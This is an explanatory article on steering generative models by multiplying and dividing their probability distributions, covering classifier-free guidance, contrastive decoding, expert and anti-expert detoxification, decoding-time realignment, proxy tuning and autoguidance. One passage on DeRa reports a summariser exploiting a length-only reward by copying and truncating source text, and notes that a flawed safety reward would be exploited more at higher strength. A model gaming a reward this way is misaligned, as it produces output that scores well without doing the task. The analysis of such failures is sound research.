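# How aligning AI models by multiplying and dividing their distributions works and fails

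## What it means to multiply and divide model distributions

A generative model produces text, images or other data by drawing at random from a probability distribution learned from examples. Distribution arithmetic combines the distributions of several such models as they generate, by multiplying or dividing their probabilities or raising them to powers. The models themselves do not change. For example, someone who wants less toxic text can run a language model alongside a second one trained on toxic comments, and divide the first model's probabilities by the second's before drawing each word.

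Multiplying and dividing distributions is a statistical idea that predates today's models. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, developed the multiplication under the name "product of experts". Division later became routine in image generation through classifier-free guidance, which *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes as a standard component of modern image generators. Researchers have since applied the same arithmetic to language models, some hoping to make the output safer. Image generation has the longer record, so it is the natural place to look for what happens when the arithmetic is applied strongly.

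### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each step, the model reads the text so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into next-token probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which makes the values positive and sum to one. The sampler draws a token from those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

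Softmax implies that a token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token at that step. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use this fact to derive what happens when the logits of two models, P and Q, are added token by token. The sum is log P + log Q + a constant. Softmax exponentiates this sum, which gives P × Q times a constant, and then rescales the results to sum to one, which removes the constant. So adding logits multiplies probabilities, and subtracting logits divides them. Multiplying all of a model's logits by a number raises its probabilities to that power, again with rescaling.

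This takes very little code. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) implements its version in three lines.

### Adding scores multiplies densities

Most image generators are diffusion models, which have no list of tokens to assign probabilities to. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) summarises the method as adding more and more random noise to training images until only noise is left, and training a model to reverse that process. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. At every step it needs the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image with respect to its pixel values. The score is like an arrow at each possible image that points towards more probable images nearby, or, in the words of *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*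 (2026), "in the direction of steepest local increase of log-density".

We can compute this arrow, the score, from a network that has only learned to remove noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives Tweedie's formula, which states that the average of the clean images that could have produced a noisy image equals the noisy image plus σ² times the score, where σ is the noise level. To get the score, we subtract the noisy image from the network's denoised version and divide the result by σ².

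Scores add the way logits do. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so adding the scores of two models gives the score of their product. The normalising constant, which makes all probabilities total one, can't be computed over the space of all images, but it doesn't depend on the image, so its gradient is zero and it drops out. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding scores gives the correct result for clean images but not for noisy ones, where the sampler spends nearly all its time, because adding noise to a product of two distributions gives a different result from multiplying the two noised distributions.

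Discrete diffusion models, a hybrid family, generate tokens by repeated denoising. With these models too, people usually multiply predictions by adding logits, according to *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* (2026).

### The general formula, with three tokens

Nearly everything that follows is a version of one expression:

tilted(x) ∝ numerator(x)^γ × divisor(x)^(1−γ)

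Here x is an output, such as a token, a text or an image. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side must be divided by its sum over all x to give probabilities. The numerator is the distribution whose traits the user wants to amplify, the divisor is the one to move away from, and the result is called the tilted distribution. The exponent γ is the guidance strength. At γ = 0 the result is the divisor, at γ = 1 it is the numerator, and values in between blend the two. Above 1 the divisor's exponent is negative, which means dividing by it, and the result differs from the divisor more than the numerator does.

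The same expression is easier to understand as numerator × (numerator ÷ divisor)^(γ−1). The numerator model supplies the starting probabilities, and the ratio corrects them. Merchant and Levy describe three cases of such a correction: a ratio near one leaves a token alone, a ratio well above one raises its probability, and a ratio well below one lowers it. When the numerator is an aligned model and the divisor is the model it started from, the logarithm of this ratio, or log-ratio, is also a reward in the reinforcement learning sense, which matters when choosing the two models.

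Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C. The numerator is the aligned model, and the divisor is the reference model, which is the model before alignment training. At γ = 2, the formula becomes aligned² ÷ reference.

| Token | Reference | Aligned | Aligned ÷ reference | Aligned² ÷ reference | Tilted, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.117 | 0.783 |
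| C | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.00 | 0.160 | 0.112 |

The last column is the fifth column divided by its total, 1.427. Training halved the probability of A, and guidance then cuts it by about two thirds. Training raised the probability of B, and guidance raises it further. People want the method to extend the effects of training in this way.

C is improbable under both models, but its probability rises from 4 percent in the aligned model to 11 percent in the tilted distribution because it has the largest ratio of the three. It also ends up slightly ahead of A, although both models put A far ahead of C, the aligned one by more than seven to one. The calculation is correct, because the formula depends on relative change and C's probability quadrupled. The result would be the same whether it quadrupled because alignment training taught the model something about C or because two small estimates happened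 to differ.

### Four methods that are cases of it

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) wanted to generate images that match a class label more clearly. Dhariwal and Nichol had done this by adding the gradient of an image classifier to the diffusion model's score, which required training an extra classifier on noisy images. Ho and Salimans used Bayes' rule to remove the classifier. The probability that an image x has label c is proportional to p(x|c) ÷ p(x), the image's probability given the label divided by its probability without one, so two generative models can replace the classifier. They used one network for both models, and randomly hid the label during part of the training so that the network learned to work without it. Hiding it 10 or 20 percent of the time worked about equally well, and 50 percent did worse. The sampler then follows (1+w) times the score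 with the label minus w times the score without it.

The labelled model is the numerator and the unlabelled model is the divisor. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) writes the intended target as p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ), but adds that guided samplers do not draw from it. Ho and Salimans pointed out that the difference between two learned scores is generally not the gradient of any classifier, because training does not force a neural network's output to be a gradient. The Bayes argument inspired the method but does not fully justify it, and the case for the method rests on the images it produces.

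*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. The numerator is the model's distribution given the user's prompt, and the divisor is the same model's distribution without the prompt. No special training was needed, because a language model can already continue text whose beginning is missing.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) pairs a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" from the same family, such as OPT-13B (13 billion parameters) and OPT-125M (125 million), and searches for text that maximizes the expert's log-probability minus the amateur's. Small models produce more repetitive and off-topic text than large ones, so dividing by a small model should suppress those faults in the large one. The score has exponents 1 and −1, which don't fit the general formula. O'Brien and Lewis made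 it fit by rewriting it as (1+β) times the expert's logits minus β times the amateur's. The 2022 version is the limit as β grows without bound, where only the token with the highest expert-to-amateur probability ratio keeps any probability. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses O'Brien and Lewis's form unchanged.

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) combined a base model, an expert trained on non-toxic comments, and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. The resulting distribution is base × (expert ÷ anti-expert)^α. They also tried using the base model as the expert, which reduces the expression to the general formula with the base as numerator and the anti-expert as divisor.

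| Method | Numerator | Divisor | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two experts | first expert | second expert, with a positive exponent | γ between 0 and 1; the plain product gives each expert exponent 1 |
| Classifier-free guidance | model with the label or prompt | same model without it | γ = 1 + w |
| Contrastive decoding | large expert | small amateur | γ = 1 + β; the original has exponents 1 and −1 |
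| Expert and anti-expert | base model as its own expert | anti-expert | γ = 1 + α; a separate expert makes it a three-model product |

The exponents in the general formula always add up to one, so where the two models agree, the result matches them at every strength. The plain product lacks this property, because multiplying two identical experts gives p², which is sharper than either. In the original contrastive decoding, the exponents sum to zero, so the score is the same for every token on which the models agree. O'Brien and Lewis included the leading 1+β for a similar reason, to keep the strength of the contrast separate from the overall scale of the logits and therefore from the sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are.

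The strengths in the last column are not all on the same scale. Ho and Salimans, O'Brien and Lewis, and Liu and colleagues count from 0, so 0 means the method is off. Sanchez and colleagues count from 1. A strength of 1 therefore means no guidance in their paper and a full step of extrapolation in the others. In classifier guidance, the number also depends on the starting model. Ho and Salimans note that weight w on a model already conditioned on the label is in theory the same as weight w+1 on an unconditional model. From here on, γ = 1 always means no guidance, so published settings need converting. The images that Ho and Salimans show at w = 3 have γ = 4. O'Brien and Lewis's default of β = 0.5 is the same strength as the γ = 1.5 that Sanchez and colleagues used on their benchmarks. Liu and colleagues ran the version without a separate expert at α = 2, which is γ = 3.

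### And, or, and more of the difference

Multiplying, averaging and dividing are easy to confuse because each takes two models and returns one distribution, but they give token C very different probabilities in the three-token example. Multiplying the reference and aligned probabilities and rescaling gives C a probability of about 0.001. Averaging them gives 0.025, and dividing them, as above with γ = 2, gives 0.112.

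A product behaves like "and", because an output scores high only if every model gives it reasonable probability. Hinton gives the example of experts on English sentences, where one enforces consistent tenses, another makes subject and verb agree in number, and a third puts adjectives in the usual order. None of them is a good model of English, but a sentence must satisfy all of them to have high probability under the product. In the lecture notes *Approximate inference in Energy-Based Models* (2013), Hinton points out that any expert can veto an output by giving it probability zero, so a product should not contain overconfident experts. He also shows that products sharpen quickly, because multiplying M bell curves of equal variance divides the variance by M.

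Averaging model distributions works like a logical "or". An output keeps a fair share of probability if any one of the models gives it high probability, and no model can rule it out alone. The drawback, according to Hinton, is that an average is always vaguer than the distributions it combines.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, make this contrast precise using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that depends on the direction of comparison. When the weights sum to one, the product is the distribution that minimises the total divergence from itself to the models, which is large if it puts probability where some model has almost none. The average minimises the divergence from the models to itself, which is large if it leaves out anything a model gives high probability. In a small demonstration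 with GPT-2, they multiply its predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", which should favour people who are both. Carl Sagan scores well under the product of whole-completion probabilities, while James Baldwin, a likely answer to the author prompt, scores poorly because he is improbable under the physicist prompt. Across their text-generation tasks, strategies that favour consensus, including the product, consistently beat averaging the probabilities.

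Language models output probabilities, so their distributions are easy to average or multiply. For diffusion models, only multiplying and dividing are easy. The score of an average depends on how much probability each model gives to the image, and, as Du and colleagues explain, the usual diffusion model supplies a score but not that probability. This is one reason research on image models developed around multiplying and dividing.

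Dividing one distribution by another is closer to "more of the difference" than to "not", although it is sometimes presented as "not". *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022), for example, represents an image with one concept and without another as p(x) times a quotient, with the wanted concept in the numerator and the unwanted one in the denominator. In an example from Li and colleagues, a large model continuing a passage gives significant probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which are already in the text, and only 0.1 to the right continuation, "1961". The small model is even more likely to repeat those words, so the ratio of the large model's probabilities to the small model's strongly favours "1961". The system had no instruction to avoid repetition or prefer dates. Division amplified whatever separated the two models, which in this case favoured the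 right answer.

The user specifies a direction by choosing two models, and that direction includes every difference between them. Unwanted differences do less harm in a product of positive powers, because each model can only restrict the others.

### Why people who align models use it, and what it costs

Alignment training adjusts a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. When we divide the aligned model's distribution by its reference model's, a γ above 1 extends the change beyond where training left it, in the same direction.

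The first advantage is that the main model needs no retraining. Liu and colleagues argued in 2021 that models were already growing too large for most researchers to fine-tune (train further on new examples). Their experts and anti-experts needed only a little training. A version trained on about 650 toxic comments, which took roughly three minutes on one graphics processor, cut toxicity to about the level of the strongest competing method. Contrastive decoding needs no training if a small model from the same family is available.

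An operator can also adjust the strength at run time. Training fixes how far a model has moved from its reference, but with γ in the sampler, the operator can change γ between requests or set it back to 1 to recover the original model exactly.

The method also works on frozen models, including some whose weights are not public. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's public interface, which returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The share of harmless prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 still fell from 0.515 to 0.111. The method needs log-probabilities, so it can't be used through an interface that returns only finished text.

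However, combining models requires more than one prediction per step, which roughly doubles the computation when the two models are the same size. Sanchez and colleagues report nearly twice the computation for guided text, and Ho and Salimans's sampler evaluates its network twice at every denoising step. When their sampler used half as many steps to match the speed of a classifier-guided model, its images scored slightly worse than that model's, though they otherwise scored better. An aligned model and its own reference model are the same size, so the pairing of most interest for safety also needs about twice the computation.

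Small auxiliary models add much less computation. O'Brien and Lewis estimate that using a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur with a 65-billion-parameter expert adds 3.25 percent to the computation. Merchant and Levy's rule of thumb is that adding two helpers of n parameters each to a large model of N parameters raises the operations per token from 2N to 2(N + 2n). Their finance experiments used a 27-billion-parameter model with two 4-billion-parameter helpers, which adds about 30 percent. They found that even helpers that only count three-word sequences, which take almost no computation to run, effectively removed unwanted knowledge.

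The other drawback is that only some language models can be combined. Adding logits only makes sense if position 500 in one model's list stands for the same token as position 500 in the other's. Merchant and Levy picked one of their small models because it shared a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, with the models they wanted to steer. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by converting every model's predictions into probabilities over bytes, the raw units in which computers store text, but this requires a more elaborate sampler. The problem seldom comes up for an aligned model and its reference, since one is derived from the other and usually keeps its vocabulary.

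## Choosing which models to multiply and divide

When choosing a numerator and a divisor, it helps to treat their ratio as evidence of which model produced an output. Which features of the output count as evidence depends on the two models. Suppose a coin toss decides which model writes a text, and the numerator gives the text four times the probability that the divisor does. The odds are then four to one that the numerator wrote it. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) describes guidance in a similar way, with a strength above 1 pushing an image towards ones that a hypothetical classifier would more confidently attribute to the numerator.

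| Numerator | Divisor | An output has a high log-ratio if |
|---|---|---|
| aligned model | its reference model | alignment training made it more likely |
| small tuned model | same small model, untuned | tuning made it more likely at the small scale |
| small model of text to keep | small model of text to forget | it is more typical of the text to keep |
| model of liked images | model of disliked images | it looks more like the liked images |
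| full model | smaller, less trained version | the better-fitted model finds it more plausible |
| model with the prompt | same model without it | it fits this prompt better than prompts in general |

For an aligned model and its reference, the log-ratio also has a second meaning, which comes from the way alignment training works.

### An aligned model's log-ratio is its reward

Many alignment methods start from a reward, a number r(y) that should be higher the more people like the output y. Developers usually fit it to human comparisons between pairs of outputs. For a given prompt, training then looks for the distribution π that maximises

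average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ reference)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty keeps the model close to its reference, so that it stays fluent and doesn't exploit flaws in the reward, and β sets the size of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Written as a sum over all possible outputs, the objective is

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) ÷ reference(y))]

Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

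−β Σ π(y) × log(π(y) ÷ [reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β)])

The product in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't sum to one. We call their total Z and divide by it:

ideal(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

The objective then becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ ideal). Training can't change Z, which depends only on the reference and the reward. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible π is the ideal distribution. Taking logarithms gives

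log(ideal(y) ÷ reference(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z

The log-ratio of the aligned model to its reference equals the reward divided by β, minus a constant that is the same for every output to the same prompt. So anyone who has both models can recover the reward, up to that constant and the scale β, without access to the reward model.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this result to work out what guidance does to an aligned model. Their method, called DeRa, has a parameter λ that is the same as γ here. Suppose we had trained with a weaker penalty, β/γ instead of β. The ideal model would then be proportional to reference × exp(γr/β). But exp(r/β) is just the ratio of the aligned model to the reference, times Z. Substituting it gives

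reference × (aligned ÷ reference)^γ = aligned^γ × reference^(1−γ)

up to a constant. This is the tilted distribution. Guiding an ideally aligned model at strength γ therefore gives the same distribution as retraining it with penalty β/γ. If the developers trained with β = 0.1, setting γ = 2 gives the model they would have got with β = 0.05.

If we treat the three tokens in the earlier example as complete outputs, the rise in token C may therefore be correct. The log-ratios of A, B and C are −0.69, 0.53 and 1.39. If the aligned model were ideal, C would have the highest reward, 0.86β above B, and halving the penalty really would raise C from 4 to 11 percent. The rise is a mistake only if C's ratio doesn't reflect the reward.

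In practice, DeRa's outputs scored much like those of models retrained with the matching penalty, including at strengths above 1.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, but real training runs for a limited time and ends up, at best, near it. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any fine-tuned model is still the exact optimum for *some* reward, namely β times its own log-ratio. So the algebra always holds, but the reward it extrapolates is whatever the model learned, including accidental effects of training. A model retrained with half the penalty might not have the same accidental effects, in which case it would differ from the guided model.

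The reward also has to measure what we want from the model. *DreOPD* (Lin, Cai et al., 2026) proves that, under the ideal assumptions, the average reward never falls as γ rises. Its slope is the variance of the reward across outputs, divided by β. But this result only covers the reward used in training. In one DeRa experiment, a summariser was rewarded only for writing summaries of a certain length. A model could earn the full reward by copying the source text and cutting it off at the right point, and the quality of the summaries fell as the length reward rose. If a safety reward has a similar flaw, the model will exploit it more at a higher γ.

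Finally, the proof applies to whole outputs. Z is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute, so Liu and colleagues combine the logits and normalise at each token instead. This weights each token by its own ratio and ignores how well the possible continuations would score. The result generally differs from the sequence-level product, so it is only approximately equivalent to retraining.

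### A divisor that is already partly aligned

So far the divisor has had none of the reward in it. Lin and colleagues work out what happens when it has some. Take a base model p and an aligned numerator proportional to p × exp(r/β). Suppose the divisor already carries a fraction ρ of the same tilt, so that it is proportional to p × exp(ρr/β). Raising the numerator to the power γ and the divisor to the power 1−γ gives p times exp(r/β) raised to the power

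γ + (1−γ)ρ = 1 + (γ−1)(1−ρ)

This is the effective strength. With γ = 3, it is 3 if the divisor is unaligned (ρ = 0), as intended, but only 2 if ρ = 0.5. As ρ approaches 1, the two models converge and the effect of guidance vanishes for any γ.

This can easily happen with language models, because there are often several possible references. Preference training usually starts from a model that has already been trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). DeRa uses this model as its reference, but a pretrained model with no fine-tuning would also work. If the example answers already taught the model half of what the developers want it to refuse, dividing by the fine-tuned model gives ρ = 0.5 for refusals. Dividing by the pretrained model would give the full strength, but it would also amplify everything else that fine-tuning taught, such as the format of a chat answer.

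An operator could compensate for a partly aligned divisor by raising γ. With ρ = 0.5, reaching an effective strength of 3 takes γ = 5. But using a less aligned divisor is better, because the log-ratio is multiplied by γ−1, so any random error in it counts four times at γ = 5 instead of twice at γ = 3.

The formula also allows a negative ρ, meaning a divisor worse than the base model, which makes the steering stronger. Lin and colleagues tried this when training an image generator to surpass its teacher, applying the arithmetic to the training target rather than at inference. Rounding the reference model's predictions to 8 bits raised the score for rendering legible text from 0.928 to 0.936, while rounding to 4 bits lowered it to 0.923. These effects are small but fit the paper's explanation that mild damage increases the contrast, while heavier damage fills it with artefacts of the damage.

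### Borrowing the difference from smaller models

Sometimes the aligned version of a large model doesn't exist or is too expensive to train. Mitchell and colleagues' solution, emulated fine-tuning, is to take the log-ratio from a small pair and add it to the log-probabilities of a large base model:

large base × (small tuned ÷ small base)

Here a third model, a large base model, supplies the starting probabilities. In one illustration, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with the wrong place. The small base model gives high probability to both places and the year of birth, so the ratio favours places over years. The large base model favours correct facts, including ones that don't answer the question. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio gives the right city.

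Mitchell and colleagues tested this on three families of models, with GPT-4 as the judge. A large base model combined with a small tuned pair achieved nearly 70 percent of the gain in factual accuracy that a large tuned model has over a small tuned one. Making the base model larger mostly improved factual accuracy, while making the tuned pair larger mostly improved helpfulness. So the combined model gets its knowledge from the large base model and its way of answering from the small pair.

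Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the same formula on a wider set of tasks in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, where they called it proxy tuning. They steered the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with the 7-billion-parameter chat and base versions, and compared the result with the 70-billion-parameter chat model, which Meta had tuned directly.

| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B base | 70B steered by 7B pair | 70B chat |
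|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate (%) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems, correct (%) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (%) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (%) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, true and informative (%) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, steering closed 88 percent of the gap between the base model and the chat model. It removed all of the measured toxicity but closed only about half of the gap in arithmetic. The average makes the gain from steering look much larger than it is, because the small chat model already scores far above the large base model on every test. A fairer comparison is with the small chat model alone, which the steered model beats by 5.5 points on instructions and 9 points on arithmetic.

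We can also group the same three terms as small tuned × (large base ÷ small base). Proxy tuning is then contrastive decoding applied to a small tuned model, and the ratio measures what extra scale adds. This grouping explains a case where proxy tuning failed. Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in Python as the tuned model to steer a 13-billion-parameter base model. The steered model solved 65.7 percent of one set of programming problems, while the small specialist alone solved 68.9 percent. The researchers hypothesise that more general pretraining adds little to a model already tuned for a particular domain.

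Transferring a difference assumes that tuning would have changed the large model's log-probabilities in the same way as the small model's. The models can come from different families. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* requires only a shared vocabulary, and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes that requirement by combining the models over bytes. In its experiments, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steered Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model.

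Merchant and Levy used a pair of small models to remove knowledge from a large one, to reduce look-ahead bias in finance. A language model asked to predict events of 2015 may remember what happened, so tests on past data can make a trading strategy look better than it is. Retraining a large model on text from before 2015 would cost too much. Their method, divergence decoding, trains one small model on the material to forget and another on similar material to keep. It then multiplies the large model's probabilities by those of the second small model and divides by those of the first. In one test, they collected company takeovers that a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had memorised, and split them into deals to forget and deals to keep. After steering, the model named far fewer of the memorised targets when asked to suggest a company to buy, and its score on a general knowledge test hardly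 changed.

Merchant and Levy also found that differences in formatting between the two small models can outweigh the difference in their knowledge. For example, if the large model is writing a numbered list, one small model may assign high probability to a company name after "1." while the other assigns it to a ticker symbol. The ratio at that position then reflects formatting. They reduced the problem by training both small models on questions and answers that the large model had generated, so that all three used the same format.

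### Separate models of liked and disliked outputs

The reference model isn't always the best divisor, even when it is available. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, compared two ways to steer the image generator Stable Diffusion XL using people's choices between the images in about 900,000 pairs.

One way was to align the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, and use the aligned model as the numerator and the original as the divisor. The other way needed no preference training. It fine-tuned one copy of the original model on the preferred images and another on the rejected ones, using the ordinary denoising loss for both. At each sampling step, it added the difference between the two copies' predictions, times a chosen strength w, to the original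 model's prediction. In terms of distributions, this is original × (liked ÷ disliked)^w.

Each method's score is the percentage of the time that automatic scoring models rated its image higher than the original model's, averaged over six scorers and two sets of prompts. Sampling directly from a DPO model scored 65.2 percent. Guidance with the aligned model and its reference scored 70.3 percent, and guidance with the liked and disliked models scored 70.8 percent. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the liked and disliked models had a clearer advantage, 68.8 against 63.7 percent. No people judged the images. One of the six scorers, PickScore, comes from the same project as the training data, so these figures partly measure how well each method fits that dataset.

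A model trained on disliked images should be a useful divisor. Fine-tuning on preferred images moves a model towards what people like, but also towards whatever else is common in the dataset, such as popular subjects and the look of the generators that made the images. Dividing the fine-tuned model by the original amplifies both shifts. A model trained on the disliked images has moved towards the same subjects and look, so dividing by it instead cancels most of the shift towards them and leaves the preference.

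In *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two divisors, keeping the numerator and the starting model the same. The average PickScore was 22.11 without guidance, 22.33 with the original model as divisor and 22.43 with the disliked model. A score for how well images match their prompts also improved slightly more with the disliked model, while a third score was marginally lower. The advantage is small, but such pairs of models are easy to make. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 examples of predominantly red images and another on 1,000 that were not. Dividing the first by the second raised a measure of redness from 5.91 to 6.80, but the images lost some quality, with PickScore falling from 22.11 to 21.85.

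The log-ratio of such a pair is no longer the reward from a preference-training objective. Lu and colleagues show that the algebra still holds, because any two distributions that are both positive over the relevant outputs define a log-ratio, and the tilted distribution is optimal when that log-ratio is the reward. But if preference training didn't produce the ratio, the theory doesn't link it to what people prefer, and it only measures which of two datasets an output resembles more.

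### A weaker version of the same model

In all these pairs, the numerator has a trait or a piece of information that the divisor lacks. Karras and colleagues showed that it can be enough for the numerator to be better trained. Their method, autoguidance, divides an image model by a smaller, less trained version of itself. Both models learn the same task from the same images and receive the same class label.

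They measured the results with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. Their small model scored 2.56 on the ImageNet dataset at 512 × 512 pixels. Classifier-free guidance improved this to 2.23. Autoguidance reached 1.34, using a divisor one size smaller with a sixteenth of the training. Most of the gain came from the shorter training. A divisor of the same size as the model but with less training gave 1.51, while a smaller one with the same training gave 2.13.

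According to Karras and colleagues, this works because a weaker diffusion model makes similar errors to a stronger one, but larger. Training heavily penalizes a model for leaving out any training image, so a model with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces malformed images. A weaker version spreads its probability even more widely in roughly the same places, so the ratio of the stronger model's probability to the weaker one's falls as an image gets less realistic. Guidance therefore pushes the sampler back towards realistic images.

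Dividing a model by a worse one works only if both have the same kind of fault. Karras and colleagues tested this by taking a model with an FID of 2.56 and damaging it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The FID rose to 4.98 at 5 percent dropout and to 15.00 at 10 percent. Dividing the lightly damaged model by the heavily damaged one brought the FID back to 2.55. The same happened when they damaged both models by adding noise to their inputs. But when one model had dropout and the other had noisy inputs, no guidance strength above 1 helped.

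A worse model is therefore not always a useful divisor. Karras and colleagues found that artificially damaging a well-trained model and dividing by the result "did not work at all", because the damage didn't resemble the model's actual faults. Dividing a low-precision model by an even lower-precision copy didn't help either. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) calls the requirement "compatible errors", meaning errors in the same direction but larger, and proposes to get them by switching on dropout in the main model, which avoids training a second one. Since dropout is also a form of artificial damage, anyone using this method should first check that it improves their own model.

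### Why dividing helps if the model is already right

If a model had learned the correct distribution of images for each label, the best guidance strength would be γ = 1, and any other value would distort that distribution. But nearly all image generators need guidance to produce good pictures, so the models must have some error that division happens to correct.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MCLR*, argue that standard training separates the classes too little. When they started from the same random noise but changed the label, the images often kept a similar layout, and the features specific to each class were weak or missing. They describe the fault with a simple model in which part of the overall distribution leaks into each class:

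learned(x|c) = (1−η) × true(x|c) + η × true(x)

Here η is the share that leaks. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and that 90 percent of images labelled "cat" should have pointed ears, against 10 percent of images labelled "dog". Half of all images then have pointed ears. If η = 0.2, the model will draw them on only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82 percent of its cats. Dividing by the unlabelled model with γ = 1.45 brings the share back to 90 percent. At γ = 3 it overshoots to 99 percent, leaving only 1 percent of cats with folded ears instead of 10 percent.

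A single value of γ fixes this example exactly because it has only two outcomes. When many features have leaked to different degrees, no single γ can fix them all.

Li and colleagues tested their explanation by fine-tuning models to correct the fault, making each image more likely under its own label than under other labels. Without guidance, the fine-tuned models produced much better images than before, closer in quality to guided ones. The researchers also proved that the score used in classifier-free guidance is the exact optimum of a weighted version of their training objective. Both results support the idea that guidance makes up for weak separation. But fine-tuning didn't close the gap everywhere, and they acknowledge that the errors of real models are probably more complicated than a simple leak.

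Weak separation can't be the whole explanation, because autoguidance improves FID more than classifier-free guidance does, even though its two models receive the same label and their ratio needn't separate classes. In both explanations, the divisor has *more* of a fault that the numerator also has. In classifier-free guidance, the unlabelled model mixes the classes completely and the labelled one mixes them a little. In autoguidance, the undertrained model spreads its probability much too widely and the full model spreads it somewhat too widely. Division extrapolates from the worse model through the better one, which gives a distribution closer to the true one if the strength is right.

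It is less clear that this applies to an aligned language model and its reference. Alignment training makes a deliberate compromise between the reward and the penalty rather than trying to copy a true distribution, and under the ideal assumptions the aligned model has exactly the compromise its developers chose. Guidance above γ = 1 then improves the model only if they set β too high or if training stopped before reaching the optimum. Either can happen, but the fact that guidance works in image models is not evidence that either has happened in a particular language model.

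### What makes a good pair

Most importantly, the two models differ only in the trait that the user wants to change. Lu and colleagues came close to this when they tried to stop an image model from imitating Studio Ghibli's animation. Their divisor was the same model with a small public add-on that makes it draw in the Ghibli style. The usual alternative is a negative prompt, in which the divisor is the original model given a text description of the style. They set both methods to remove the same amount of the style, using prompts that asked for it by name. A measure that is negative for illustrations and positive for photographs was −1.78 without steering. The negative prompt moved it to +1.92, so the illustrations had turned into photographs. With the add-on as divisor, it was −2.10, and the images were still illustrations. The words "Studio Ghibli" evidently evoke drawing in general, while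 the models with and without the add-on both draw illustrations when asked, so their shared tendency to draw cancels.

Many convenient pairs of models differ in more than alignment. Tuning one image model for safety raised its safety score from 0.958 to 0.990, but its realism score fell from 3.5 to 0.2 because it drifted towards anime. Dividing the tuned model by its base model would amplify that drift too. Using two models that share most of their weights doesn't help much. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, aligned models by training a single added layer without changing the others. With Qwen2.5-7B, this still reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems from 82 to 73 percent. That loss is part of the difference between the two versions, and at γ = 2 accuracy fell further, to 66 percent.

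A released chat model and its base model are probably among the less clean pairs for safety purposes, because chat training teaches many things besides refusing harmful requests. Liu and colleagues found that the tokens proxy tuning affected most were mainly to do with reasoning and style. To amplify only refusal, a better pair would be two copies of the same model, trained for the same number of steps on the same prompts in the same format, one with safe answers and the other with unsafe ones. The method of Jiang and colleagues suggests this design, and Merchant and Levy's formatting problem shows why the details have to match.

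The systematic difference between the models also has to be large enough to outweigh the random differences, as Karras and colleagues note. Two networks trained separately differ at random because they started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order. Starting both models from the same checkpoint should reduce this randomness, and choosing a divisor with as little of the wanted trait as possible increases the systematic difference. But a divisor that is too different from the main model is no longer comparable to it. In their tests, a divisor two sizes smaller than the main model still helped, but the results became very sensitive to the strength.

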